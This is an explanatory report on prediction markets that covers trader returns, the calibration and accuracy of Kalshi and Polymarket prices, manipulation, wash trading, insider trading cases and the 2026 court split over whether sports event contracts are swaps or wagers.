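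It isn't fair to compare the 30% to 40% of Polymarket users who made money with the 3% of traders who did in Brazil. The Brazilian figure covers people who traded for more than 300 days, by which time fees and mistakes had added up. Many Polymarket users have made only a few trades, and someone who makes one bet at 50 cents has almost an even chance of being ahead.

Unlike either group, ordinary shareholders can trade too much and still make money, because the companies they own can grow. In *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth* (2000), Barber and Terrance Odean studied households with accounts at an American discount broker from 1991 to 1996. The households that traded most still earned 11.4% a year, although trading cost them more than a third of the market's 17.9% return.

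### AI systems as traders

*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six AI models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from January 12 to March 9, 2026. The models included Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers were at Arcada Labs, which runs the test, and Harvard University. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model received the latest prices and decided whether to trade. It could search the web and read its own notes, and could put no more than 15% of its account into one market.

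All six models lost money on Kalshi over eight weeks, with losses ranging from 16.0% to 30.8% and averaging 22.6%. The models that did more research did no better than the others. Results depended more on whether a model's first predictions were accurate and whether it made good use of the accurate ones.

The same models also traded on Polymarket from February 9 and lost only 1.1% on average. This doesn't show that Polymarket is easier, because the two tests differed. On Kalshi every model got the same list of 29 types of market, while on Polymarket the models could search the whole exchange for markets that suited them. The Polymarket test was also half as long. On both exchanges the models accepted existing offers instead of posting their own, so they had the same disadvantage as other takers.

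A newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gained 6.02% on Polymarket in three days of trading with simulated money. Three days is too short to separate skill from luck, and simulated orders don't move the price. On Kalshi, the same model looked at the available markets and made no trades, so it broke even, while all six models that had traded there with real money lost some of it.

Developers have since replaced these models with much stronger ones, so the losses from early 2026 are a poor guide to what an AI system could earn now. Professional traders also use AI differently. One firm spends more than $200,000 a year on data feeds, servers and AI coding agents, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by the Roosevelt Institute. Its software can place thousands of orders a day and respond to small changes in price. If systems like this improve, the extra profit must come from other people on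 the exchange, including customers who ask a chatbot which contract to buy.

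## Whether speculation makes the forecasts better or worse

The markets in which ordinary traders lose money do usually produce accurate forecasts. On Kalshi, sports contracts that cost 60 cents in their last two days pay out about 60% of the time. Prices are less reliable in politics, for events months away, and for contracts few people trade. Politics has more trades per contract than most subjects but the least accurate forecasts, so more speculation does not always improve them.

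### How closely prices match results

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, measured the calibration of prices, or how well they match results, using 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. Le fitted this formula to groups of trades:

ln(q / (1 − q)) = a + b × ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the price in dollars and q is the chance that a contract at that price pays out. If a is 0 and b is 1, the price equals the chance. If b is above 1, prices are too close to 50 cents, so contracts on likely events are too cheap and those on unlikely events are too expensive. If b is below 1, prices are too far from 50 cents.

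| Kalshi contracts | b in the last hour | b one to two days ahead | b over a month ahead | Average gap between price and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.52 | 1.73 | 11.7 points |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.74 | 0.8 points |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.99 | 1.21 | 1.36 | 0.7 points |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.82 | 1.20 | 1.6 points |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.97 | 1.37 | 1.6 points |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 2.2 points |

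If a is 0, a political contract that costs 70 cents a week before it closes has about an 83% chance of paying out, and a weather contract that costs 90 cents in its last hour has only about an 82% chance. The weather traders may be overreacting to the latest forecast. Le left out prices below 5 cents and above 95, so the table doesn't cover the very cheap contracts on which buyers lose the most.

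Political prices look inaccurate partly because a few huge events account for much of the trading. Traders priced a Trump victory in 2024 at around 60 cents for weeks, and every contract traded at that price counts as evidence that likely events were underpriced. Le allowed for this by resampling whole events instead of single trades, and still found political prices too close to 50 cents. Political prices on Polymarket were also too close to 50 cents, but the two exchanges covered many of the same elections, so the second result is weaker confirmation than it seems.

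Kalshi's economic contracts have done well against professional forecasts. Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026) compared them with surveys and interest-rate futures in *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*, a Federal Reserve working paper. About 150 days before a Federal Reserve meeting, Kalshi's average error on the interest rate was very similar to that of the professionals the New York Fed surveys. Kalshi was more accurate than Bloomberg's survey of forecasters on headline inflation, and roughly matched it on unemployment and core inflation, which excludes food and energy.

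On the day before each meeting since 2022, the outcome that Kalshi's traders thought most likely was always the one that happened, and Kalshi's error was significantly smaller than that of futures. Some of this advantage may come from how the two forecasts are built. A futures price reflects an average of the possible outcomes. If traders see a 90% chance of no change and a 10% chance of a quarter-point cut, the futures price implies a cut of 0.025 points, which is wrong whatever happens. Kalshi's most likely outcome, no change, would be exactly right nine times in ten.

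Kalshi's bigger advantage is probably speed. The New York Fed's survey comes out about every six weeks, while Kalshi's prices change all day. In July 2025, for example, the price of a contract on a rate cut that month rose to 25 cents after two Fed governors spoke, then fell after a strong employment report.

Polymarket did less well against a small group of "superforecasters", people picked for their unusually good records, whose predictions the company Good Judgment sells. Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket's “Most Accurate” Claim* compared the two on decisions by four central banks. The superforecasters had the lower error on 76% of days, and their average error was 0.135, against 0.159 for Polymarket. Good Judgment was evaluating its own forecasters, but the method is easy to check because it used a standard score and the same dates for both sides.

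Contracts on company earnings show why a forecast should be compared with a sensible baseline. Gomez Cram, Guo and colleagues, at London Business School and Yale, studied contracts on whether a company's earnings would beat analysts' expectations. One day ahead, the contracts were right 78% of the time and analysts 62%, according to City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* Large American companies beat expectations about 75% of the time, so someone who always answered yes might have come close to 78%. The prices also contained other information, because they helped predict how investors would react to the results, but they overreacted in the short term.

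### The elections of 2024 and 2026

Crane and Strumpf scored daily forecasts from the last month of the 2024 campaign. They used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25. The last three forecasters in the table publish models based on polls.

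| Forecaster | Presidency | Seven battleground states | 19 Senate races | 24 House districts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 0.166 | 0.167 | 0.090 | 0.229 (16 districts) |
| Kalshi | 0.185 | 0.182 | 0.090 | 0.241 |
| PredictIt | 0.219 | Two states only | Two races only | None |
| Silver Bulletin | 0.241 | None | None | None |
| The Economist | 0.252 | 0.213 | 0.108 | None |
| FiveThirtyEight | 0.252 | 0.230 | 0.094 | 0.192 |

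The markets' forecasts of the presidential race scored clearly better than the models', but that comparison depends on a single result. Kalshi and the other markets without tight betting limits gave Trump an average chance of 57% to 60%, while the models gave him 50% or 51%. If Harris had won, a 57% forecast for Trump would have scored 0.325, worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast scores whoever wins. The seven battleground states aren't separate tests either, because Trump won all of them.

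The markets did worst where people traded least. Kalshi opened its House contracts six days before the election, and they drew $236,000, compared with $168 million for its two main presidential contracts. A trader who bet on Kalshi according to FiveThirtyEight's House forecasts would have earned 58 cents per dollar staked, before fees. The same strategy in the presidential race would have lost 92 cents per dollar. Crane and Strumpf see the House result as a sign that small markets give traders too little reason to do research, but they admit that they can't rule out bad luck with their sample.

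In 2026 the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and the forecasters who had been most confident in them did best. The Silver Bulletin gave the party an 82% chance of winning the Senate, the forecasting site FiftyPlusOne 79%, Polymarket 76% and Kalshi 75.5%, according to Morris (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*. Morris, who founded the site, notes that its forecasts beat Kalshi's in both chambers on all 95 days from August 1. But the forecasts on those days were all for the same two results, and a forecaster who favored the Democrats for no good reason would have had the same record.

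Superforecasters also beat Polymarket on 16 Senate races, scoring 0.086 against its 0.101 (lower is better), according to Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026). Those scores assumed a Democratic win in Alaska, which was still too close to call, but the superforecasters were ahead either way. Almost 40% of the gap came from Iowa, where they gave the Democratic winner a 52% chance and Polymarket gave him 43%. They were also more confident than Polymarket about the Democrats who won in Ohio, Michigan, Kansas and South Carolina. A slight bias toward one party can make a forecaster look excellent in a year when that party does well.

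A New York Times analysis of the whole campaign found that markets did no better than election forecasts for most of the race, but did better near the end, when the polls had become stale (quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?*, 2026). Morris, whose site came first in the Times ranking, agrees that the markets were ahead on individual races in the final days (*The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster*, 2026). Williams's *Prediction markets vs. polls* (2026) also reports that markets beat late polls at identifying the winners of several key races.

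Traders could read the polls and most of the models for free, so matching them for months isn't much of an achievement. The late improvement is more impressive and suggests that traders were adding something the models lacked.

In August 2026 a candidate named Hong lost a Wisconsin primary after Kalshi's market had given her a 95% chance of winning. Fortune (2026) reported that Kalshi's co-founder Luana Lopes Lara replied, "5% is not 0%". She was right that one loss is very weak evidence against the forecasts. A fair test would take every candidate ever given a 95% chance, including those in races that drew little attention, and count how many lost.

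Bell, a live tracker of political contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, reports that the favorite won 85.9% of the elections that both exchanges covered, and that prices one day ahead had a Brier score of 0.08. Many elections have an obvious winner, so these figures are more useful for comparing the exchanges with another forecaster on the same races than for judging the exchanges on their own.

### The traders who know more

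In *Prediction Market Accuracy*, an April 2026 paper covering 1.72 million Polymarket accounts, Gomez Cram and three colleagues attribute accurate prices to an informed minority and reject the usual explanation, the wisdom of crowds. LeCompte reports in *Wisdom of a Few?* that this minority consists of the roughly 3% of accounts that passed their test of skill and another 0.1% that were market makers.

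The test compares an account's real profit with what it would have made if the direction of each trade had been random. Suppose someone made five trades and gained $100 on each. Reversing a trade turns the $100 gain into a $100 loss, so the random versions of this account make nothing on average. Only 1 in 32 of them matches the real profit of $500.

The test is good at screening out people who got rich on one large bet. Half of the random versions of such an account also win the bet, so the test labels the account lucky however big the profit was. It does the same to somebody who trades once and knows the answer, so the accounts labeled lucky probably include a few insiders.

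People who know little about the events can also pass the test. Someone who always sells overpriced long shots will do well over time without studying any of them. Related bets can also make a trader seem more skilled than they are. If a trader backed Trump in ten states and the test reversed each trade separately, one correct guess would look like ten.

The researchers' best evidence against luck is that when they tested the skilled traders again on other events, 44% passed. If the first result had been luck, the share should have been closer to the 3% of all accounts that passed, or somewhat higher because active traders pass more easily. A small group of traders therefore seems to be better than the rest, although more than half of those who passed once did not pass again.

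It's harder to show that the skilled 3% of traders make the prices accurate. Skilled accounts bought the winning side almost by definition, so their trades are persuasive evidence only for events that weren't used to select them. The test also can't show what would happen if the other 97%, whose losses pay the skilled traders, left the market.

Crane and Strumpf found more evidence for an informed minority on Kalshi. Casual customers leaned slightly toward the party that won their home area. Customers with more than 100 trades, who did 93% of the trading, showed no such lean. About 86% of the traders were men and half were under 30, so they were very different from the electorate, but they still produced good prices.

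Party loyalty had a stronger effect on PredictIt in 2016, under its $850 limit. Registered Republicans put 58% of their shares on Trump, and registered Democrats put 36%. A limit like that restrains committed partisans and well-informed professionals equally, but there are usually more partisans. The limit may be why PredictIt did worse than the other markets in 2024, though high fees could also have kept its prices from moving far enough.

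### What retail money adds and distorts

Uninformed traders make research profitable for others, but they can also push prices away from the evidence, as *The Wisdom of Large and Small Crowds* points out. Which effect is larger depends on how many informed traders take part.

Gruca and Rietz (2026), in *Forecasting 2026 Congressional Control*, compared Kalshi with the Iowa Electronic Markets, which succeeded the small university market of 1988 and still limit traders to $500. They tested whether one day's price changes on either exchange helped to predict the next day's on the other, and found that neither exchange consistently led. Kalshi's prices sometimes had momentum, meaning that a rise made another rise more likely, while Iowa's had none.

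Momentum makes a price a worse forecast, because if a price of 60 cents is likely to drift up to 63, then 63 was already the better estimate. Gruca and Rietz think that Kalshi's size attracts large speculators, hedgers and people who buy whatever is going up. Still, the Iowa market, where stakes are tiny, kept pace with the much bigger Kalshi, at least in daily data. Daily data can't show whether Iowa's traders were copying Kalshi's prices within the same day.

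Someone who thinks a contract is worth 70 cents buys less as the price approaches 70 cents, while a momentum trader buys more as the price rises (*Price Formation in Field Prediction Markets* (2022)). The study uses this difference to look for informed traders. The balance between the two types should affect whether extra money makes a price more or less accurate.

Le found another possible distortion. In Kalshi's political markets, b was 1.19 for trades of a single contract and 1.74 for trades of more than 100, so the big trades happened at less accurate prices. Le found no such difference in sports and only weak evidence of one on Polymarket. This is compatible with Crane and Strumpf's finding that the heaviest traders were the least swayed by politics, because they counted how often people traded, while Le measured the size of each trade. Someone who made a single $50,000 bet would be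 a large trader by Le's measure but not by theirs.

Real money seems to improve forecasts when information is hard to find. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) summarizes earlier research that compared real-money exchanges with ones where people trade for points. The two forecast sports about equally well, but real money improved accuracy for other events. Pride may be enough of a reward in sports, where anyone can read about an injured quarterback, but few people will spend a week studying a Senate race for points.

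These results suggest that the first few million dollars help a forecast much more than the next hundred million. Kalshi's prices were much less accurate than FiveThirtyEight's forecasts on House districts, where people traded $236,000, and slightly more accurate on Senate races, where they traded $10 million. People traded far more on the presidential markets, but one election can't show whether that made the prices more accurate. Iowa's market complicates the pattern because its stakes are tiny, although its traders bet on control of Congress and can find plenty of free research on it.

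### Attempts to push the price

A manipulator is a trader who cares more about moving the price than making money. For example, a campaign might want its candidate to look like a winner to encourage donors. In theory the attempt should fail, because if a manipulator pays 60 cents for a contract worth 50, anyone who notices can make 10 cents by selling to them, and that selling pushes the price back down.

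Laboratory results support the theory. In *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market* (2006), Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter gave half of the traders a bonus for a high price. The others expected this and became less willing to buy at high prices, so the market stayed as accurate as one without bonuses. Everyone in the experiment knew that manipulators might be present, which isn't true of most customers on an exchange.

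For *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?* (1998), Colin Camerer tried to manipulate racetrack betting by placing bets of $500 and $1,000 on horses, then canceling them shortly before the race. Other bettors did not follow. Rhode and Strumpf made large random trades on the Iowa market in 2000 and found that prices soon returned to about where they had been.

In *How Manipulable Are Prediction Markets?* (2025), Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi report making random trades in 817 markets on Manifold, a site that uses play money. Prices partly recovered, but the effects were still visible 60 days later. Prices were harder to move in markets that had more traders or an outside source of probabilities for comparison. Traders might correct prices faster when real money is at stake, though many real-money contracts have very few traders.

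The best-known suspected case of manipulation is from 2012, when one Intrade customer accounted for about a third of all the money bet on Mitt Romney in the final two weeks of the campaign. David Rothschild and Rajiv Sethi estimated from the trading records that he lost about $4 million. Other traders did not fully correct Intrade's price for Romney, which stayed above the price on Betfair, the British exchange. This may have been because American customers couldn't easily trade on both exchanges.

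The French trader who staked over $30 million on Trump in 2024 shows how hard it is to tell a manipulator from a confident buyer. Sethi suggested at the time that manipulation probably explained the price, but withdrew the suggestion two weeks later, after the trader's identity and motive became known. In the last month before the election, Polymarket's price for Trump averaged 2.4 points above Kalshi's, so even if his purchases explain the whole gap, they changed the forecast very little.

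Moving the price of a small contract takes much less money. *Gambling on Democracy* (2026), a briefing by the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a research and advocacy group, examined 7,466 contracts on the 2026 congressional races as of August 10 and found that only 13% had attracted $10,000 or more. The group's *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms* (2026) reports that 1% of wallets accounted for 68% of the midterm betting on Polymarket. The group treats this concentration as a danger in itself, but it could also result from informed traders correcting the price. The small contracts are the more serious worry because traders earn almost nothing by correcting their prices.

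Publicity gives manipulators another reason to move prices. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) describes a study by Ibrahim and Zaki, who found that news outlets cite a Polymarket contract more often in the days after its price jumps. A manipulator could therefore get a headline by spending a few thousand dollars on an obscure contract, and the headline would have its effect before other traders corrected the price.

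### Trades that people make with themselves

Wash traders buy from themselves or a partner to make a market look busy, so they take no risk and need no opinion about the event. In *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (2025), Allen Sirolly, Hongyao Ma, Yash Kanoria and Rajiv Sethi searched Polymarket for wallets that rarely held a position for long and traded mostly with other wallets that behaved the same way. They estimated that wash trading made up about a quarter of all volume over three years, peaking near 60% in December 2024.

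Many of the traders probably hoped to qualify for a future giveaway of a Polymarket cryptocurrency token, since such giveaways often reward activity. Polymarket charged almost no fees at the time, so the trades cost them very little. Kalshi's taker fee would make the same trades expensive.

Wash trades often leave the price unchanged, so they do little direct damage to a forecast, but they mislead people about how much confidence to have in it. A reader may trust a price because $1 million has changed hands, when only $400,000 of that came from real customers and a much smaller bet than the volume suggests could move the price. Studies that weight prices by trading volume can also go wrong, because they give too much influence to the contracts that look busiest.

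### Insiders

Someone who already knows the answer can make a price more accurate than any amount of research could, and Hanson has long defended insider trading in prediction markets for that reason. To a customer who bought the contract as a financial asset, insider trading looks much more like cheating, because the insider's whole profit comes from people who had no chance of winning.

Insiders also make trading more expensive for everyone else. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents and 1 in 20 of the people who accept a market maker's offers knows the result. The market maker loses 50 cents to each insider, so to break even it has to earn 2.6 cents from each of the other 19 people, which is more than Kalshi's fee. If it widens the spread to cover the loss, fewer people trade, and the price may become less accurate in the weeks before any insider arrives.

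American law has traditionally been more tolerant of trading on private information in derivatives than in shares. A farmer can sell wheat futures knowing that his own crop has failed, because hedging would be impossible otherwise. But the CFTC's rules forbid trading on information taken in breach of a duty, and Congress has barred federal employees from using confidential government information in these markets.

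In 2026, federal prosecutors brought two such cases over trades on Polymarket. In April they charged an American soldier who they say was involved in the January operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. They allege that he bet about $33,000 on contracts connected with the operation and made roughly $400,000. He pleaded not guilty that month. Prosecutors also charged a Google employee, alleging that he used the company's unpublished rankings of the year's most popular searches to make about $1 million on contracts about those rankings.

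Both cases weaken the argument that insiders are useful. By the prosecutors' figures, the soldier paid an average of about 8 cents per contract, so anyone who checked the price while he was buying would still have thought the event very unlikely. An insider makes the most money by buying quietly and keeping the price low, but the forecast improves when the price rises to reflect what the insider knows. If the soldier's trades had moved the price, they could have warned Maduro's guards. Google was going to publish its rankings anyway, so knowing them a few days early would have helped almost nobody except the people betting on them.

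Insider information could be more valuable in other places. An engineer who knows that a bridge is unsafe, or an employee who knows that a company is hiding its losses, might be afraid to speak publicly but willing to trade, and the trade would move the price. Some companies have run internal markets partly to learn of such bad news. The employer invites its staff to trade, so they break no promise by doing so, and the people who lose money to insiders know the rules in advance.

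Researchers have tried to measure how common insider trading is. *Whether Is Not When* mentions two studies of Polymarket, by Kendler-Kretsch and Szakonyi and by Mitts and Ofir, that flagged accounts which had traded shortly before news broke. A flag can't prove that any one trader had inside information. More than a million accounts bet on world events, so some will buy the right contract the night before by chance, and a researcher who starts from the event and works backward will find those accounts too.

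### The questions people trade on

Sports accounted for 43.2 million of the 64.7 million Kalshi trades in Le's data. Kalshi had over 38,000 contracts on finance and economics, but half of them drew 38 trades or fewer. An exchange can therefore have an excellent overall record that depends mostly on football and basketball. The record of similar contracts, at a similar time before the event, is a better guide to whether a price on inflation or a war is reliable.

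How far ahead a market is forecasting matters because questions of public interest often take months to settle. Averaged across subjects and trade sizes, b rose from 0.99 in the last hour to 1.32 more than a month ahead. With b at 1.32 and a at 0, a contract that costs 20 cents has about a 14% chance of paying out. Someone who reads long-range prices as probabilities will therefore tend to overestimate the chance of unlikely disasters.

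Many contracts about wars and political crises have a deadline, which makes their prices easy to misread. Suppose the chance of an attack is a steady 5% a month. A contract on an attack within six months should cost about 26 cents, and if nothing happens it should fall to 5 cents by the start of the last month. The danger hasn't changed, but a journalist looking at the price chart might report that tensions were easing.

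Gamblers' money doesn't correct these problems by itself, because it goes to other contracts. *Crowds Believe in You* finds that Manifold's prices, though accurate on the whole, are too optimistic about whether people will achieve their own goals, such as finishing a project. A mistake can last if few informed people care enough to trade against it, and that is probably as true of obscure public health questions as of strangers' personal goals.

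Small markets can forecast better when participants trade with an automated market maker instead of with each other. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) reports an experiment with over 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions, in which the group that traded with Hanson's automated market maker was more accurate than the group that used an ordinary order book. The sponsor who funds the market maker could lose a few hundred dollars on a question with 38 trades.

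## Whether the law counts the contracts as swaps or as wagers

In the United States, who may regulate an event contract depends on whether the law counts it as a swap (a kind of derivative) or a wager, not on how accurate its price is or how much its buyers lose. If the contract is a swap and trades on a licensed exchange, the CFTC regulates it and federal law overrides state gambling law. If it is a wager, each state can license, tax or ban it. In 2026, two federal appeals courts applied the same sentence of the statute to Kalshi's sports contracts and reached opposite conclusions.

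### The statute

The Commodity Exchange Act began in 1922 as a law on grain futures, and Congress has widened it several times. In 1974 Congress created the CFTC, partly because exchanges faced different rules in different states, and gave it "exclusive jurisdiction" over futures trading. In 2010, after the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act extended the law to swaps.

In finance, "swap" usually means an agreement to exchange payments, such as a fixed interest rate for a variable one. Congress chose a much broader definition with six parts. Kalshi relies on the part that covers any contract for a payment that depends on whether, or to what extent, an event or contingency occurs, provided it is "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence".

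Three other provisions determine what happens to a contract that meets the definition:

- The CFTC has exclusive jurisdiction over swaps that trade on a designated contract market such as Kalshi.
- Ordinary people may enter into swaps only on such an exchange. Trading swaps elsewhere is generally for institutions.
- Under the "special rule", the CFTC "may determine" that an event contract is contrary to the public interest if it involves unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or something similar. Exchanges may not list a contract that the agency has rejected on this ground.

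Under the CFTC's June 2026 proposal, the agency can use the special rule to ban a contract only if it is an event contract, involves one of the listed activities, and is contrary to the public interest. On this reading, a contract can involve gaming and still be legal.

Until 2000, exchanges had to show that each new futures contract would not be contrary to the public interest. The CFTC took this to mean that the contract needed an economic purpose, such as hedging, though it says it never banned a contract for lacking such a purpose. Congress then repealed the requirement and let exchanges certify their own contracts. A contract can now be lawful even if nobody has a risk to hedge with it.

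Congress's recorded debates include only one discussion of the special rule, a short exchange between two senators in July 2010. Blanche Lincoln, who wrote the rule, said that it would be easy to build contracts around the Super Bowl or the Kentucky Derby, and that people would use them "solely for gambling". But the CFTC argues from this exchange that Congress knew such contracts were possible and still wrote "may" in the rule instead of banning them.

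In April 2026 Lincoln wrote to the agency from her consulting firm that the Super Bowl has "strong commercial value" because it affects advertising, clothing sales and hotels. Her letter is poor evidence of what Congress meant sixteen years earlier, and a conversation between two senators is only slightly better evidence.

### How the CFTC changed its mind

In 2008 the CFTC asked the public how to treat event contracts. It called them "information aggregation vehicles", meaning tools for collecting what people know, and accepted that they might be of no use for hedging. It received 31 comments and took no further action.

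In June 2010 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission approved contracts on the opening-weekend ticket sales of the film *Takers*, because film companies' profits depend on ticket sales. A month later, Congress excluded box-office receipts from the Commodity Exchange Act's definition of a commodity, which had previously excluded only onions, and the contracts never traded.

Rule 40.11, which the CFTC adopted in 2011, is worded more strictly than the statute. An exchange "shall not list" a contract that involves, relates to or references gaming or the other listed activities. But the rule also lets the agency review such a contract for 90 days and then approve it. The CFTC now argues that this review would make no sense if the ban were automatic. The rule also left "gaming" undefined, which caused problems for the next thirteen years.

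| Year | Contracts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Nadex, on control of Congress and the presidency | The CFTC refused them as gaming with no use for hedging |
| 2021 | ErisX, on professional football games, for businesses only | ErisX withdrew them a day before the review period ended |
| 2023 | Kalshi, on control of Congress | The CFTC refused them as gaming and as unlawful under state law |

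ErisX had a better hedging argument than Kalshi has for most of its sports contracts. It planned to sell only to businesses with a commercial connection to football, such as sportsbooks with too many bets on one team, or stadium vendors who lose sales when a team plays badly. A commissioner later revealed that the agency's staff had still drafted an order refusing the contracts.

The CFTC refused Kalshi's election contracts, reasoning that gaming means gambling and gambling means staking something of value on a game, a contest or a "contingent event". By that definition, buying almost any event contract is gaming. Judge Jia Cobb rejected the argument in September 2024, ruling that the contracts involved neither gaming nor unlawful activity. She didn't decide whether they were contrary to the public interest. The agency dropped its appeal in May 2025, four months after President Trump returned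 to office.

Kalshi had defended its election contracts by contrasting them with sports contracts. Its lawyers wrote in a brief that sports contracts were contrary to an exchange's basic purpose, and that a contract involves gaming if it depends on a game, such as the Super Bowl. That argument helped Kalshi on elections, but the Ninth Circuit later quoted it against the company.

In June 2024 the CFTC proposed a rule defining gaming broadly enough to cover both sports and elections. Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* explains that the rule would have defined it as staking something of value on a game, on "a contest of others" or on the performance of competitors. The agency withdrew the proposal in February 2026. According to Dechert, it also withdrew a staff advisory that had warned exchanges about the risk of state lawsuits over sports contracts.

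On February 17 the CFTC filed a brief in the Ninth Circuit asserting its exclusive jurisdiction over prediction markets. In less than two years, under the same statute but new leaders, the agency had gone from proposing to ban sports contracts to defending its sole right to regulate them.

### The Third Circuit's ruling for Kalshi

In March 2025 New Jersey ordered Kalshi to stop offering sports contracts there. The state's constitution prohibits betting on college sports, and violators of its gambling law risk fines of up to $100,000. A federal court granted Kalshi's request to stop the state from enforcing its law, and the Third Circuit upheld that decision by two votes to one on April 6, 2026.

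In *KalshiEX, LLC v. Flaherty*, Porter (2026) wrote for the majority that sports contracts are swaps. He reasoned that the statute requires only that an event be "associated with" a potential economic consequence, and that the result of a game can have such consequences for sponsors, advertisers, television networks, teams and communities. The dissenting judge, Jane Roth, conceded that sports contracts "fit comfortably" within the definition on a plain reading.

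Porter then had to decide whether federal law preempts, or displaces, New Jersey's. One form of preemption applies when Congress regulates a field so thoroughly that it leaves no room for the states. New Jersey described the field as gambling, which states have long regulated, but Porter defined it as trading on licensed exchanges, which Congress has put under the CFTC, and that definition left New Jersey little chance of winning.

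He also found that a state ban would obstruct Congress's aim of one set of national rules. Roth thought the states had kept their power over gambling. *3rd Circ. Backs Kalshi In Prediction Markets Battle With NJ* (Woolston, 2026) reports that she called Kalshi's actions a "performative sleight" meant to hide sports gambling.

### The Ninth Circuit's ruling for Nevada

On August 28, 2026, three judges of the Ninth Circuit, which covers Nevada, California and other western states, unanimously ruled against Kalshi on its sports contracts in *KalshiEX, LLC v. Assad* (Nelson and Lee, 2026). Ryan Nelson wrote the court's opinion, and Kenneth Lee added his own comments.

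Nelson agreed with Porter that federal law displaces state law for genuine swaps on a licensed exchange, such as contracts on interest rates or the weather, but he denied that a sports contract is a swap.

Part of his argument depends on the word "event". He wrote that in ordinary English the World Series is an event, but the Dodgers winning it is an outcome. He admitted that some dictionaries support Kalshi's broader meaning. The distinction also raises a problem for contracts he didn't rule on. An election is an event and its winner is an outcome, so if the distinction alone settled the question, contracts on who wins the presidency wouldn't be swaps either.

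Nelson also read "associated with" more narrowly than Porter did. He required an inherent connection between the event and an economic consequence, and excluded effects that merely follow later. Kalshi had argued that almost every event has a potential economic consequence. Lee joked that a New York Mets defeat might lead some fans to drink more beer. Nelson took Kalshi's argument as a sign that its reading would make "associated with" meaningless.

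An inherent connection is hard to define. Snow affects the economy only through ski resorts, roads and shops, much as a championship affects it through hotels and clothing sales. Nelson accepted weather contracts as swaps and wrote that weather is unlike the winner of a game, but he didn't give a test for telling the two apart.

Nelson's argument about sportsbooks is harder for Kalshi to answer. Ordinary people may enter into swaps only on a licensed exchange. If a contract on a Raiders win is a swap, then so is a bet on the Raiders at Caesars, and everyone who has placed one since the law took effect has broken it. Proskauer's *Hedge or Bet* summarizes the problem the same way. Porter had called such scenarios far-fetched and pointed out that Congress lets the CFTC and the SEC define swaps further, and that they have used this power to exclude some consumer transactions. Nelson replied that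 the agencies would need to exclude these bets only if Congress's definition already included them.

The CFTC itself has avoided drawing the line between swaps and wagers. A passage apparently from its February brief, reprinted in the *2026 Membership Book* (2026), says that doing so raises complicated questions, such as who sets the price and whether anyone can trade with anyone else. It argues that the court needed to decide only that contracts on a licensed exchange are swaps. But the definition of a swap doesn't mention who sets the price, so the agency would have to base the distinction on another part of the law.

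Nelson's opinion also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which Congress must speak clearly to give an agency power over something of great economic or political importance. Americans bet almost $150 billion on sports in 2024, and Nelson found it implausible that Congress had given the CFTC the power to regulate this betting through a few broad words in a Wall Street reform bill.

The two readings would treat some common contracts as follows. The entries marked "probably" are inferences from the judges' reasoning.

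| Contract | Third Circuit | Ninth Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Who wins a football game | A swap | Not a swap |
| Next month's inflation figure | Probably a swap | Probably a swap |
| Tomorrow's temperature | Probably a swap | Probably a swap |
| Who wins an election | Probably a swap | Undecided; a lower court must rule first |

Nelson also based his ruling against Kalshi on Rule 40.11, which he read as an automatic ban on contracts that relate to gaming. Under that reading, Kalshi had no right to list its sports contracts even if they were swaps. Porter had given the rule little weight because the CFTC had never used it against a sports contract.

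Nelson used a hypothetical to show why the CFTC's silence shouldn't matter. If Kalshi certified a life insurance policy as an event contract and the CFTC did nothing, nobody would conclude that all 50 states had lost the power to regulate that policy.

Lee agreed with most of this but had a doubt about the special rule. He reasoned that if Congress let the CFTC choose whether to ban gaming contracts, perhaps some contracts on unusual sports events can be swaps. He saw no need to settle the point while Rule 40.11 remained in force.

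Katten's *Sports Bets or Swaps* notes that the court didn't specifically address another part of the swap definition, which covers any contract that becomes "commonly known to the trade as a swap". Kalshi could argue that its contracts qualify, but accepting that argument would let an industry escape state gambling law by agreeing to call its products swaps.

### Other courts and tribal land

Neither appeals court made a final decision about the contracts. Both were deciding whether a state could enforce its law while the lawsuit continued. In the Third Circuit, Kalshi only had to show a "reasonable" chance of winning, which that court defines as one "significantly better than negligible". But the judges did disagree about what the statute means, and lower courts have divided too.

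| Federal court | Date | Ruled for |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland | August 2025 | The state |
| Middle Tennessee | February 2026 | Kalshi |
| Southern Ohio | March 2026 | The state |
| Arizona | May 2026 | Kalshi |
| Southern New York | July 2026 | The state |

Kalshi's victory in Arizona probably won't last, because the state is in the Ninth Circuit. When Freshfields wrote about the Nevada ruling, appeals were pending in the Fourth Circuit, which includes Maryland, and in the Sixth, which includes Tennessee and Ohio.

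The outcome matters to brokers as well as exchanges. The Ninth Circuit (2026) rejected Robinhood's argument that sports contracts are swaps, citing the decision it had issued against Kalshi that same day.

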